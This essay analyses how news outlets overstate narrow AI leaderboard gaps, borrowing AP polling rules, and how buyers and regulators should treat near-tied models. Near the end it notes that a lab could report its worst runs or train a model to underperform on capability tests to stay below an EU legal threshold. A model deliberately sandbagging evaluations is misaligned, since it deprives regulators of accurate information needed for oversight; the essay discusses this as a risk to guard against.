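The article also called Moonshot's Kimi K3 the highest-rated coding model because it led Arena's web development leaderboard. On Arena's separate coding leaderboard, Kimi K3 was tenth that week, 24 ± 23 points behind the leader.

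### Ties in the text, ranks in the table

IT之家 prints an interval and a vote count for every model in its tables, and its autumn reports include a note that gaps within the margin of error count as ties. Yet the tables number every model, and the text often describes tiny differences as victories. On 16 November IT之家 called Carbon and Argon joint first, then ended its summary by announcing Google's "new king". A week later it wrote that Neon had pushed Muse Wonder out of third place, when the gap was 2 ± 11 points. It also wrote that Claude Fable 5.2 had pushed Opus 4.6 down to eighth, although both models had 1503 points.

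Changes in rank can mislead readers even when scores barely move. Kimi K3's score rose by a point that week, but the model fell from 20th to 22nd because three new models entered above it. The article's text said it had climbed a place.

IT之家 sometimes makes the opposite mistake and calls models tied when they are not. In July it described Anthropic's reasoning models in the top five as tied because they were all within 15 points of each other. A fixed number of points can't determine whether models are tied, because each pair has its own margin of error. Fable 5 was 13 ± 8 points ahead of the model in fifth place.

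Still, IT之家 saves its strongest language for some of the clearest leads. In November it described Fable 5.2 as far ahead on Arena's agent leaderboard, where the model scored 27.44% ± 3.0 and the runner-up 19.12%. The site prints the intervals, so readers can check its wording against them.

### Headlines with and without a winner

The Chinese business site Huxiu reported on 29 October that Google had retaken first place among large models. The article, *谷歌重夺大模型第一，华尔街却不买账* (黄, 2026), listed Google's Carbon model at 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, without a margin of error. Huxiu also reported that Carbon trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on coding agents and was not yet available to most users.

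Artificial Analysis had called Carbon "the new #1" in its headline but noted in the text that the model did not lead in coding or knowledge work. On the firm's AA-Briefcase test, for instance, Carbon was 69 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The firm's announcement gave Carbon 59 points on the main index, one fewer than Souissi's report did, a difference as large as the lead Souissi reported.

The Next Web, a technology news site, gave two titles to its article on the launch of Gemini 4 Neon, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026). The headline was about speed and price, which are probably more useful to most readers than the model's rank. In the page title, which browsers and search engines use, Neon "ranks third in AI tests".

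China Daily's headline, *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026), is more cautious than IT之家's. IT之家 reported in its headline the same week that Kimi K3 had entered Arena's top ten for the first time. The model was ninth with 1486 ± 11 points, but Arena's rank-spread rule would have put it anywhere from fourth to at least 19th, and China Daily's wording would be fair at any of those ranks.

A headline can also name a winner and include doubt about the result. *Gemini 3.8 Live’s Extended Thinking Model Beats OpenAI and xAI*, from the investment site Insider Monkey, continues "Barely, and Maybe Briefly".

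### How the Associated Press reports a close race

Political reporters have dealt with this problem for decades. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency whose style guide many newsrooms use, has rules for saying who leads an opinion poll. Adams, in *Polls Are Ever-Important*, sets out the advice that the agency's polling editor, Emily Swanson, gives its reporters. It starts from the margin of error for one candidate's share:

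- If the gap is more than twice the margin, one candidate is leading.
- If the gap is between one and two times the margin, a candidate is "apparently leading" or "slightly ahead".
- If the gap is smaller than the margin, the race is close or about even.

Swanson avoids the phrase "statistical dead heat" because it is inaccurate if the candidates differ at all. For the same reason, she would presumably object to calling Carbon and Argon joint first.

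The doubling comes from how shares in a poll move together. As Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains, if one candidate's share is too high by chance, the other's is probably too low. For shares p₁ and p₂ in a random sample of n people, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √( [p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / n ).

In a poll of 1,067 people with shares of 48% and 43%, each share has a margin of about 3 points, but the 5-point gap has a margin of 5.7. A reporter following Swanson's advice would call the first candidate slightly ahead. When other candidates take a large part of the vote, the margin for the gap is a smaller multiple of the margin for a single share. This helps explain the looser rule that Poynter, a journalism institute, passes on from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, that a lead usually has to be 1.5 to 2 times the margin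 for a single share to be significant.

When two Arena scores have equal intervals, the margin of error for the gap between them is only about 1.4 times the margin for each score, so doubling the single-score margin would be too strict. The AP's steps still work if the reporter first calculates the margin for the gap. A gap larger than this margin is a lead, a gap of at least half the margin puts a model slightly ahead, and a smaller gap means the models are about even.

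The next table applies this to claims from 2026, using the scores and intervals IT之家 published at the time. The gaps are in Arena points.

| Date | Claim | Source | Gap | Wording under the adapted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Claude Fable 5 is first | Elmarhar | 3 ± 8 | About even with Opus 4.6 |
| 21 July | Anthropic is ahead of other companies | Elmarhar | 14 ± 11 | Leading |
| 21 July | Anthropic has the whole top five | Elmarhar | 1 ± 9 | Fifth and sixth about even |
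| 7 September | Fable 5 keeps first place | IT之家 | 2 ± 6 | About even with Opus 4.6 |
| 7 September | GPT-6 Astra is first for web development | IT之家 | 35 ± 29 | Leading |
| 16 November | Carbon takes first place | IT之家 | 4 ± 11 | About even with Argon |
| 23 November | Carbon holds first place | IT之家 | 7 ± 11 | Slightly ahead of Argon |
| 25 November | Google has the whole top three | 杨 | 2 ± 11 | Third and fourth about even |

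This rule is lenient for a leaderboard, which ranks hundreds of models instead of a few candidates, so one is more likely to come out ahead by luck. GPT-6 Astra passed the test in September with only 1,199 votes. By 22 November its web development score had fallen by 33 points, while Kimi K3's had fallen by 15 and Qwen 3.8 Max's had not changed.

Reports of a change need even more care. In Pew's example, a candidate's lead grows from 5 points in one poll to 8 in the next, but the margin of error for that 3-point change is ±8 points. Pew advises looking for a pattern across many polls. Weekly Arena tables can't confirm a change this way, because each one includes most of the votes from the week before. About a third of the votes behind Fable 5's September score were already in the July table.

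### The AP's other rules

The AP also limits how prominently its reporters can use polls. According to its stylebook, as reproduced by the American Press Institute, results that try to preview an election "must never be the lead, headline or single subject of any story". Easton (2018), in *Updating our polling guidance*, announced this rule when the agency added a chapter on polls. David Scott, the editor who oversaw its polling unit, called good pre-election polls "intoxicating for journalists" and said the 2016 election was a reminder of their limits.

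The headline rule exists mainly because voters can change their minds before election day. A leaderboard describes the present, so the rule does not carry over directly. The stylebook's standards for publishing a poll are more relevant. A poll must come from a source with no stake in the result, which would rule out a lab's own launch table as the only evidence for a headline. It must also represent the population it describes, usually through random sampling. Arena's visitors choose to take part, so they are not a random sample of AI users, though the 2018 chapter allows some surveys of volunteers after a thorough review.

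Even a correctly calculated margin leaves out such errors. In Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center called the margin a "fatally flawed metric", although it was all that pollsters had to offer. Critics quoted in the article argue that few people understand the margin and that it can mislead on its own.

### One headline rewritten

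Elmarhar's headline could have read "Anthropic Leads Arena's Chat Ranking, With Its Top Models About Even", which is two words longer than the original. The article could then have explained that Fable 5 had 1,507 points and Opus 4.6 had 1,504, a gap smaller than the 8-point margin of error.

Describing a statistical tie as "about even" is safer here than in an election. A candidate who is really 5 points ahead will normally win, so a poll that cannot detect that lead misses something important. Fable 5's true lead over Opus 4.6 could plausibly have been as large as 11 rating points, but even then it would have won only 51.6% of votes between the two.

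### How people read ranks

Readers may also see larger differences in a ranked list than the scores justify. *The Top-Ten Effect* (Isaac and Schindler, 2014) found in six studies that consumers mentally divide long ranked lists into groups and exaggerate the difference between neighbours on either side of a boundary. The boundaries tend to fall at round numbers, so a move from 11th to 10th seems more impressive than one from 10th to 9th. IT之家's headline about Kimi K3 entering the top ten emphasised such a boundary, although the model had gained one place and had the same rounded score as the models just above and below it.

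The length of a list also affects how people judge the items on it. NYU Shanghai's *Beyond Rankings* describes ten experiments, including one in which researchers changed the length of a bakery's bestseller list. The top pastry sold better when the list was longer, although total pastry sales stayed the same. Across the experiments, people rated items on longer lists more highly and would pay more for them, but saw smaller differences between neighbouring items. If the same holds for AI, the leading model looks better at the top of a list of 427 than at the top of a list of ten, but the second-place model looks closer to it.

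People also pay more attention to rank than to how many others are on the list. Bocconi University reports research in which managers favoured an employee with a better rank on a shorter list over one with the same relative standing on a longer list. The preference disappeared when they saw percentiles. Percentiles would put Carbon, Argon, Neon and Muse Wonder in the top 1% of Arena's November leaderboard. That would help a reader who wants to know which models are among the strongest, but it would hide the evidence that Carbon is ahead of Muse Wonder.

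Hospital ratings raise similar problems. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, warns that patients may overestimate small differences in performance when they misread complex figures. *The problem with composite indicators* cites simulations in which about 30% of American hospitals would change their official star rating from one year to the next by chance alone.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

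Editors might worry that a margin of error will make readers doubt the whole report. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, while others also saw either a numerical range or a sentence explaining that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop with the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the report's writers was almost unchanged by the range but 0.36 points lower with the sentence.

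The researchers then pooled the first four experiments. The effects below are in standard deviations, so −0.15 means average trust fell by 15% of the typical spread between people.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a live article saw one of three versions of its opening, which reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. One gave the plain figure, another called it "estimated", and a third added a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 participants, the range raised perceived uncertainty by 0.19 standard deviations but had no significant effect on trust in the number or the statisticians. The range included the previous month's figure, so it gave readers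 a reason to doubt the reported rise.

Adding only the word "estimated" to a number did not make people see it as more uncertain. The "±" format that Arena uses lowered trust in the number by about a third of a standard deviation in one experiment, but not significantly in another. Giving an estimate followed by a full range did not significantly lower trust in either experiment. Making the range half or twice as wide had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers who see 1526 ± 10 beside 1522 ± 5 may therefore notice that both scores are uncertain without working out whether the gap is meaningful, so the reporter has to tell them.

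Later work found broadly similar results. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,519 people in several countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Giving a numerical range lowered trust in the number slightly at most and did not affect trust in its source. The published version notes that reactions varied between countries.

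Averages can also hide negative reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies in which 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust, while women in the more-educated groups generally wanted to see it.

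None of these experiments used an AI leaderboard, so applying their results to one is an inference. The findings on trust probably carry over fairly well, because they were similar for unemployment, tigers and climate change. There is less reason to assume that people choose an AI model as they choose a pastry, since they can often try several models free. The experiments on uncertainty also measured whether people trusted a number, not whether they could tell which of two numbers was really larger. In a survey by AP-NORC and USAFacts, which the American Press Institute summarises, most Americans did not trust generative AI to give them accurate answers, but this is a different kind of doubt and is little evidence of how they would read a ranking of the models.

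### The case for naming a winner

Readers want to know who is ahead. When the AP introduced its polling rules, David W. Moore, who writes about polls, doubted that they would change much. He says in *Doubts About AP Poll Guide*, published by Ethics AdviceLine for Journalists, that "we all want to know who's winning the horse race". An article that only explains why nobody can tell who is ahead may lose readers to one that names a winner.

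Ranking also makes information easier to use. *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards* compared earlier research with an online survey of people using German hospital report cards. Both supported listing hospitals in order of performance, although the researchers call their recommendations preliminary. They also point out that a publisher who ranks hospitals is responsible for deciding which differences are meaningful. An editor who prints a leaderboard has the same responsibility.

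Printing ties is not a simple solution, because Arena's old shared ranks favoured models with few votes. Under that system, Muse Spark 1.1 would have tied with Fable 5 for first place in July, while Opus 4.7 would have been fourth despite having one point more than Muse Spark. Few newspapers have room to explain that. Giving each model a range of ranks can also confuse readers. *The problem with composite indicators* acknowledges that readers may think a rating is meaningless if one hospital has between two and four stars and another between three and five.

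A numbered list is also roughly right about larger differences. On 22 November Carbon was 26 ± 11 points ahead of the model in tenth place, so a reader who took the list literally would be wrong about very little except the order of neighbouring models. The argument for a ranking is therefore fairly strong in an overview of the field, but much weaker when the whole story is that one model has overtaken another, because the reader then learns only the part of the ranking that the votes haven't settled.

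## Buying a model when the leaders are tied

When two models are about even, a buyer still has to choose one or pay for both. How much their ranking should affect that choice depends on prices, the cost of changing models later and, for public bodies, procurement law.

### How buyers use rankings

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. GSA says the platform lets staff explore models before they decide what to buy. According to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, GSA checks each model for unsafe output such as hate speech, measures how well it answers questions, and tries to break it before offering it on the platform.

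Agencies can see GSA's evaluations, but these don't have to produce a single winner. One official told FedScoop that "you can define 'best' in any number of ways", including cost, speed, usability and sensitivity to bias. FedTech (2025) describes how agencies can also write their own tests and track what each model costs them. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to help GSA with testing, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*.

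Private buyers get plenty of advice about rankings. The consultancy Kearney publishes an *LLM Leaderboard* for executives and plans to update it every quarter. A commentary in Fortune (2025) advised companies to test models on their own work rather than assume that the top model on a leaderboard is the obvious choice. Ware (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argued that benchmark rankings had become less useful because the leading models were so close.

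There is little evidence that a leaderboard has decided a purchase. The venture capital firm a16z, which discloses that it invests in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies and concluded that the market was changing too fast to name a lasting winner. The Decoder reports that 78% of them used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* attributes OpenAI's lead to its early start, its brand and its links with other office software. A high rank may have helped a model get onto a company's shortlist, but the usage figures don't measure companies' reasons for choosing a model.

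### Close scores in procurement law

US federal agencies often choose between bids through a best-value tradeoff, in which they may pay more for a better proposal or accept a weaker one at a lower price. Losing bidders can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has long held that evaluators' point scores do not by themselves determine the winner. In *B-240268* (1990), GAO called the scores "useful only as guides to decision making" because they often reflect evaluators' differing subjective judgments.

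An agency that relies on the points alone can lose a protest. In GAO's *Midland Supply, Inc* (2006), the agency chose a cheaper, lower-rated proposal by mechanically comparing total scores. GAO found the award improper because nothing in the record showed that anyone had weighed quality against price. PubKGroup describes a similar case in which the Air Force's award decision did not mention the losing proposal. GAO allows an agency to pay extra for quality if it gives good reasons, as GAO (2014) confirmed in a case about a foreign aid contract.

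GAO doesn't treat close scores as ties, either. In *Watermark Risk Management International, LLC* (2026), the winner had 100 technical points and the protester had 87. GAO calculated that the protester would have had at most 98 if all its objections had succeeded. It would still have been 2 points behind, and the winner was about $600,000 cheaper, so the protester had no realistic chance of winning. GAO noted that the agency had looked beyond the points to the merits of the proposals.

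Under these decisions, an agency that used a benchmark to compare AI models could buy the second-placed one if it explained why. But the government has been rewriting its procurement rules since 2025, and the new text adds an approach called "highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price". Under it, a one-point lead could win a contract even at a much higher price. An agency can use this approach only if it decides in advance that trading quality against price would not be advantageous, a condition quoted in Panichelli's *Decoding a Revolution* (2026). In April 2026 agencies were applying the new rules through temporary deviations while formal rulemaking continued, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026).

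The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires public buyers to choose the "most economically advantageous tender". They can identify it by cost alone or by weighing price against quality, using criteria they publish in advance, normally with a weight for each. In TNS Dimarso (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a buyer need not publish its exact scoring method, but that the method must not alter the published criteria or weights. An EU buyer therefore has less freedom than an American one to depart from the final scores, so how it awards points matters more.

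### When ranks become points

Suppose a city invites bids for an AI model and gives up to 60 points for quality and up to 40 for price. It measures quality with a 400-question test. The lowest bid gets 40 points for price, and every other bid gets 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price.

The city could award quality points by rank, with 60 for first place, 40 for second and 20 for third, or in proportion to the scores, with 60 for the highest.

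| Supplier | Correct answers | Price | Price points | Total using ranks | Total using scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 312 | $120,000 | 30 | 90 | 90.0 |
| B | 310 | $100,000 | 36 | 76 | 95.6 |
| C | 280 | $90,000 | 40 | 60 | 93.8 |

With ranks, A wins by 14 points because it got two more questions right than B. To overcome that, B would have to bid less than $60,000, half of A's price. With scores, the two questions are worth 0.4 points and B wins.

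If luck had reversed the results, so that B got 312 right and A got 310, B would win under either method. But B would go from losing by 14 points to winning by 26 with ranks, while its lead would grow only from 5.6 to 6.4 with scores.

Converting scores doesn't always avoid the problem. Some buyers give full marks to the best bid and zero to the worst, and score the others in between. B would then get 56 quality points if C competes but none if C withdraws, even though A and B haven't changed.

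Arena scores have an arbitrary zero point, so a proportional rule gives arbitrary results. In the November table, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520, so the rule would give them 60 and 59.7 quality points. If Arena subtracted 1,500 from every score, Argon would get only 44.4. A buyer who wants to use Arena should instead convert each model's score into a win rate against a reference model named in advance.

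### The case for buying the top model anyway

Health services face a similar choice when a new treatment looks better than the old one but the difference isn't statistically significant. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that they should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant. Net benefit, as defined in *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, is

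net benefit = effect × value of one unit of effect − cost.

The argument has three main premises, which the blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* sets out:

- The buyer must choose one of the options now and can't defer the decision.
- The two possible mistakes are equally costly. Wrongly choosing A over B costs as much as wrongly choosing B over A, if the true difference is the same size.
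- The option already in use has no special status.

If these hold, choosing an option without the highest expected net benefit means expecting a worse result. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001) explain in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis* that uncertainty still matters, but for a separate decision about whether to gather more evidence.

For an AI model, the effect could be the share of requests on which the buyer gets the answer its users prefer. If model A wins a share p of comparisons with model B, a buyer of A gets the preferred answer with probability p and a buyer of B with probability 1 − p. Choosing A over B therefore adds an average of 2p − 1 preferred answers per request.

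Suppose a company sends a million requests, and each preferred answer is worth 10 cents more to it than the alternative. Carbon and Argon had the same price in November. Carbon's 7-point lead implies about 20,000 more preferred answers, worth about $2,000. Carbon might really be the weaker model, but the expected loss from that possibility is

s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

where s is the standard error of the gap, z is the gap divided by s, φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. With a gap of 7 and a standard error of 5.7, this is 0.3 Arena points, or about $90 for the million requests. A large mistake is unlikely because a much better rival would probably have scored higher, and a small mistake costs little.

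*Decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical prediction models, warns that requiring statistical significance could take samples in the millions and delay the use of better methods. It compares the decision to a statistician's choice between two bus routes. The statistician should take the route that looks better today and can still collect more travel times for the next trip.

Claxton's argument also counts against the common advice to treat tied models as equal and buy the cheapest. In *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, Dakin and Wordsworth give the example of a Scottish trial in which one fertility treatment produced six more live births per 100 women than doing nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Treating the options as equal would have favoured doing nothing, because it cost less. Yet each additional birth cost £5,604,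 and people surveyed had valued one at £10,000 or more.

In November, Argon and Gemini 4 Neon were statistically tied, with Argon ahead by 7 ± 10 points, and Neon was a quarter cheaper. At 1,000 input and 500 output tokens per request, Neon saves $1,750 per million requests. Argon is still the better buy if a preferred answer is worth more than about 9 cents.

### Where the premises break down

The model with the highest score may not have the highest expected score. Carbon's score came from far fewer votes than Argon's, so it deserves less weight. Suppose a buyer believed, before seeing the votes, that leading models' true scores varied around 1,500 with a standard deviation of 10 points. Combining that belief with the votes would give Carbon 1,521 and Argon 1,519. If the standard deviation were 5, Carbon would get 1,513 and Argon 1,516, so Argon would be the better choice. Claxton's rule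 still applies, but the buyer can't apply it using the leaderboard scores alone.

The third premise is reasonable only if the calculation includes switching costs. Suppose a company already uses Argon, and moving to Carbon would cost $20,000 for rewriting prompts and retesting software. If the move gained it $2,000 per million requests, the company would need about 10 million requests to recover the money. The leader on Arena changed twice in two months that autumn, so most companies in this position should stay with Argon until something considerably better appears.

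Long contracts are a bigger problem because they make a mistake hard to reverse. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) qualifies the original argument. When a health service can't recover some of its costs, expected cost-effectiveness is necessary for approving a treatment but not sufficient, and waiting for more research can be better. Claxton and colleagues also calculated that the price at which a health service should approve a treatment outright is always lower once it takes uncertainty and irrecoverable costs into account. By the same reasoning, a company should want a discount before committing to one AI supplier for three years.

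The assumption that all mistakes are equally harmful can also fail. A hospital may care much more about rare dangerous answers than about small differences in how often people prefer one model. Claxton's method can account for this by giving dangerous answers a large penalty, but a buyer can learn very little from an average preference score about how often they occur.

### The smallest gap worth caring about

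In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed that people selecting the best of several options should first decide the smallest difference that matters to them. They should then test each option enough times that, if the best one leads by at least that much, it has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of scoring highest. He called the range of smaller differences the indifference zone.

The hardest case is when all the other options are exactly at the edge of the zone, so Bechhofer used that case to calculate the sample size. For ten models and a probability of 95%, each model needs about

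n = (3.42 × σ / δ)²

votes, where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of a single vote on Arena's scale, about 347 points. A buyer who only cares about gaps of at least 35 points, a win rate of 55%, needs about 1,150 votes per model. Every model in the November top ten had more than 4,000. Detecting a 7-point gap would take about 28,700 votes each. If the true lead is smaller than δ, the method may pick the wrong model, but the one it picks will still be within δ of the best at least 95% of the time.

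A buyer can work out δ from its costs. For the company that would spend $20,000 to switch between equally priced models, the new model has to be 70 points better to recover that money over a million requests, but only 7 points better over 10 million. A lead too small to justify switching for a small user can therefore justify it for a large one.

### Carbon and Claude Fable 5 at two sets of prices

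In the November table, IT之家 lists Carbon at $2 for input and $10 for output per million tokens, and Claude Fable 5 at $10 and $50. Carbon was also ahead by 23 ± 11 points, a win rate of about 53%. The two models are not statistically tied, but the whole interval lies below 35 points, so a buyer with a 35-point indifference zone could treat them as equally good.

A million requests, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, cost $7,000 with Carbon and $35,000 with Fable 5. Carbon is better on average and $28,000 cheaper, so it is the easy choice. If a preferred answer is worth 10 cents, Fable 5 would have to be 100 points better than Carbon on the company's own work to justify its price.

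If the prices were reversed, Carbon would cost $28,000 more and provide about 66,000 more preferred answers, or 42 cents for each additional one (29 to 80 cents across the confidence interval). A company that values a preferred answer at 10 cents should buy Fable 5, even though Carbon is clearly ahead. A law firm that values one at $5 should buy Carbon. Statistical significance doesn't settle either decision. An agency using the "highest technically rated" approach and ranking bids by Arena score would pick Carbon at five times the price, as long as it considered that price fair and reasonable.

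These calculations assume that both models use the same number of tokens. Models that reason at length before answering can use many more, and at the real prices, the cost difference would disappear if Carbon used five times as many tokens as Fable 5. Buyers should compare the cost of a finished task, which they can measure in a trial.

### Trials, several suppliers and shortlists

A trial on the buyer's own tasks is usually worth more than better information about Arena's ranking, because models' relative strengths vary with the task. For the company above, knowing Carbon's and Argon's Arena scores exactly would be worth only about $90 per million requests. But suppose the company's best estimate of Carbon's lead on its own work is the average lead of 7 points, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Knowing the lead on its own work exactly would then be worth about $2,500 per million requests.

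A small trial would provide most of this value. If staff compared the two models' answers to 200 of the company's own requests without knowing which model wrote which, the company could expect to gain about $1,800 per million requests from a better choice. At $5 per comparison, the trial would cost $1,000 and pay for itself after about 560,000 requests. A company that sends 50,000 requests a year should skip the trial and buy the model that looks best.

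Larger buyers should test more. In one example from Claxton's *Bayesian Approaches to the Value of Information* (1999), increasing the number of patients from 1,000 to 5,000 a year raised the value of perfect information from $16 million to $82 million. A body like GSA can share the results of one test with many agencies, which makes testing worthwhile even when each agency's use is small.

Whether to buy before or after the trial depends on how easily the buyer can switch later. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes the equivalent choice in medicine, between approving a treatment while research continues and withholding approval until the results arrive. Waiting makes more sense when reversing an approval is costly, but patients may receive a worse treatment in the meantime. A company that pays by the token can start with the leader and test as it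 goes, but one about to sign a long contract should test first.

Awarding contracts to several suppliers makes it easier to change models and lets the buyer use each model for the work it does best. But the buyer must pay to maintain more than one system and may get smaller volume discounts. For a buyer with one narrow task and two nearly equal models, a second supplier mainly protects against price rises and outages.

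A shortlist is a compromise between testing every model and trusting the leaderboard. The new US rules allow shortlists through "phased acquisition", in which the agency evaluates bids in stages and tells bidders beforehand what they need to do to reach the next stage. A cut-off at third place would have the same problem as rank points, because a tiny gap could eliminate the fourth model. A possible-best set, such as Carbon, Argon and Neon from November's top ten, avoids this problem but ignores price.

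Price can justify considering a model that ranks too low to make a shortlist of possible leaders. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked 30th, 45 points behind Carbon, but cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Over a million requests of the same length, it would save $3,400 compared with Carbon and provide about 129,000 fewer preferred answers. A company that values a preferred answer at less than about 2.6 cents would do better with GLM 5.3.

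## Safety rules that depend on which model leads

When the leading models are close, a buyer who mistakenly picks the second-best one loses little, but a regulator who overlooks the strongest one may leave it without the tests and safeguards that a safety rule is meant to require. Whether the regulator needs a ranking to prevent this depends on the kind of threshold the rule uses.

An absolute threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of how many rival models can do the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has one for AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A relative threshold depends on how a model compares with others, such as whether it is at or near the front.

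Absolute thresholds track danger more closely than relative ones, since a model that can help build a weapon is just as dangerous if it ranks second. But someone has to list the dangerous abilities in advance and find a way to test for them. A relative threshold can cover abilities that nobody thought to list, because new abilities tend to appear first in the strongest models. But it can also exempt a model from safety rules because newer models have overtaken it, even though the older model is as capable as before.

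Both kinds need a rule for unclear results. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. The company had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". That let it act on a comparison between two models while it was still unclear whether the newer one had crossed the threshold. Its 2024 policy had required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, so an inconclusive test counted against the model.

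### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". They have to evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

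This threshold is relative, but a regulator can apply it without naming a single leader. The definition refers to the most advanced models in the plural, and "match" includes ties, so if three models are tied for first, all three qualify. It is harder to decide how far behind a model can be and still count as a match.

Article 51 avoids that question in most cases through a presumption. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate of the total is six operations for every combination of a parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and a token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about

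6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵,

which is just above the line. The developer can work this out from its own records and doesn't need any scores from rival models. A tie at the top of a leaderboard has no effect on the answer.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. Below the threshold, the duties apply only if the Commission designates the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Training compute therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case, and comparisons between models matter mainly when someone contests the result.

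This rule is simple, but compute is only a proxy. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* notes that some models trained with a lot of compute may pose little risk, while others trained with less may pose a great deal. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If they needed a third as much each year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. That would be reasonable if the most advanced models had moved well ahead by then, but not if the old capability was dangerous in itself. The paper recommends using compute as an initial filter. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technological change makes that necessary.

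Article 51 also mentions benchmarks and lets the European Commission supplement them. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities and says it may consider benchmarks in future. Both remarks concern a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which helps the Commission decide whether a model is general-purpose.

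### A reference model instead of a leader

Three outside experts worked out a benchmark method for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their study, which does not represent the Commission's position, is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). The method has four steps:

1. Choose a varied set of benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond for science and HumanEval for programming.
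2. Give each benchmark a weight, using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models.
3. Add up a model's weighted scores.
4. Compare the total with a threshold based on a reference model, which the regulator chooses.

To save effort, a model that scores poorly on individual benchmarks doesn't have to be tested on the rest. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference model in their example and recommended updating the benchmarks, models and thresholds every six months.

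If the threshold is based on a reference model, the regulator no longer has to know which model leads. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the leading models of November 2026 would all be far above a threshold based on it. Measurement error would matter only for models near GPT-4o's level. Until the regulator updates the reference model, the threshold stays fixed, like an absolute one. But if the regulator chose a current leader as the reference, small differences among the top models would again decide which ones had to comply.

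Such a threshold also reverses the incentive labs have on Arena, where they can test several variants and publish the best. A lab that wants to stay below a legal threshold could report the worst of several runs. The lowest of ten equally good results with independent errors would on average be 1.54 standard errors too low. A lab could also train a model to do badly on the tests, and Hobbhahn and colleagues list measures against such deliberate underperformance.

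### How close counts as a match

Suppose a regulator uses an index on which the leading model, A, scores 170 and model B scores 169. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the gap between two scores has a standard error of 2.1.

If model B scores one point below the leader, the same data can make B subject to a safety duty or exempt from it, depending on who has to prove what. If the duty applies unless the lab shows that its model is below the leader, it applies to B, because a one-point gap could easily be luck. If the duty applies only when the regulator shows that a model matches the leader, B is exempt, because no amount of testing can show that two models are exactly equal.

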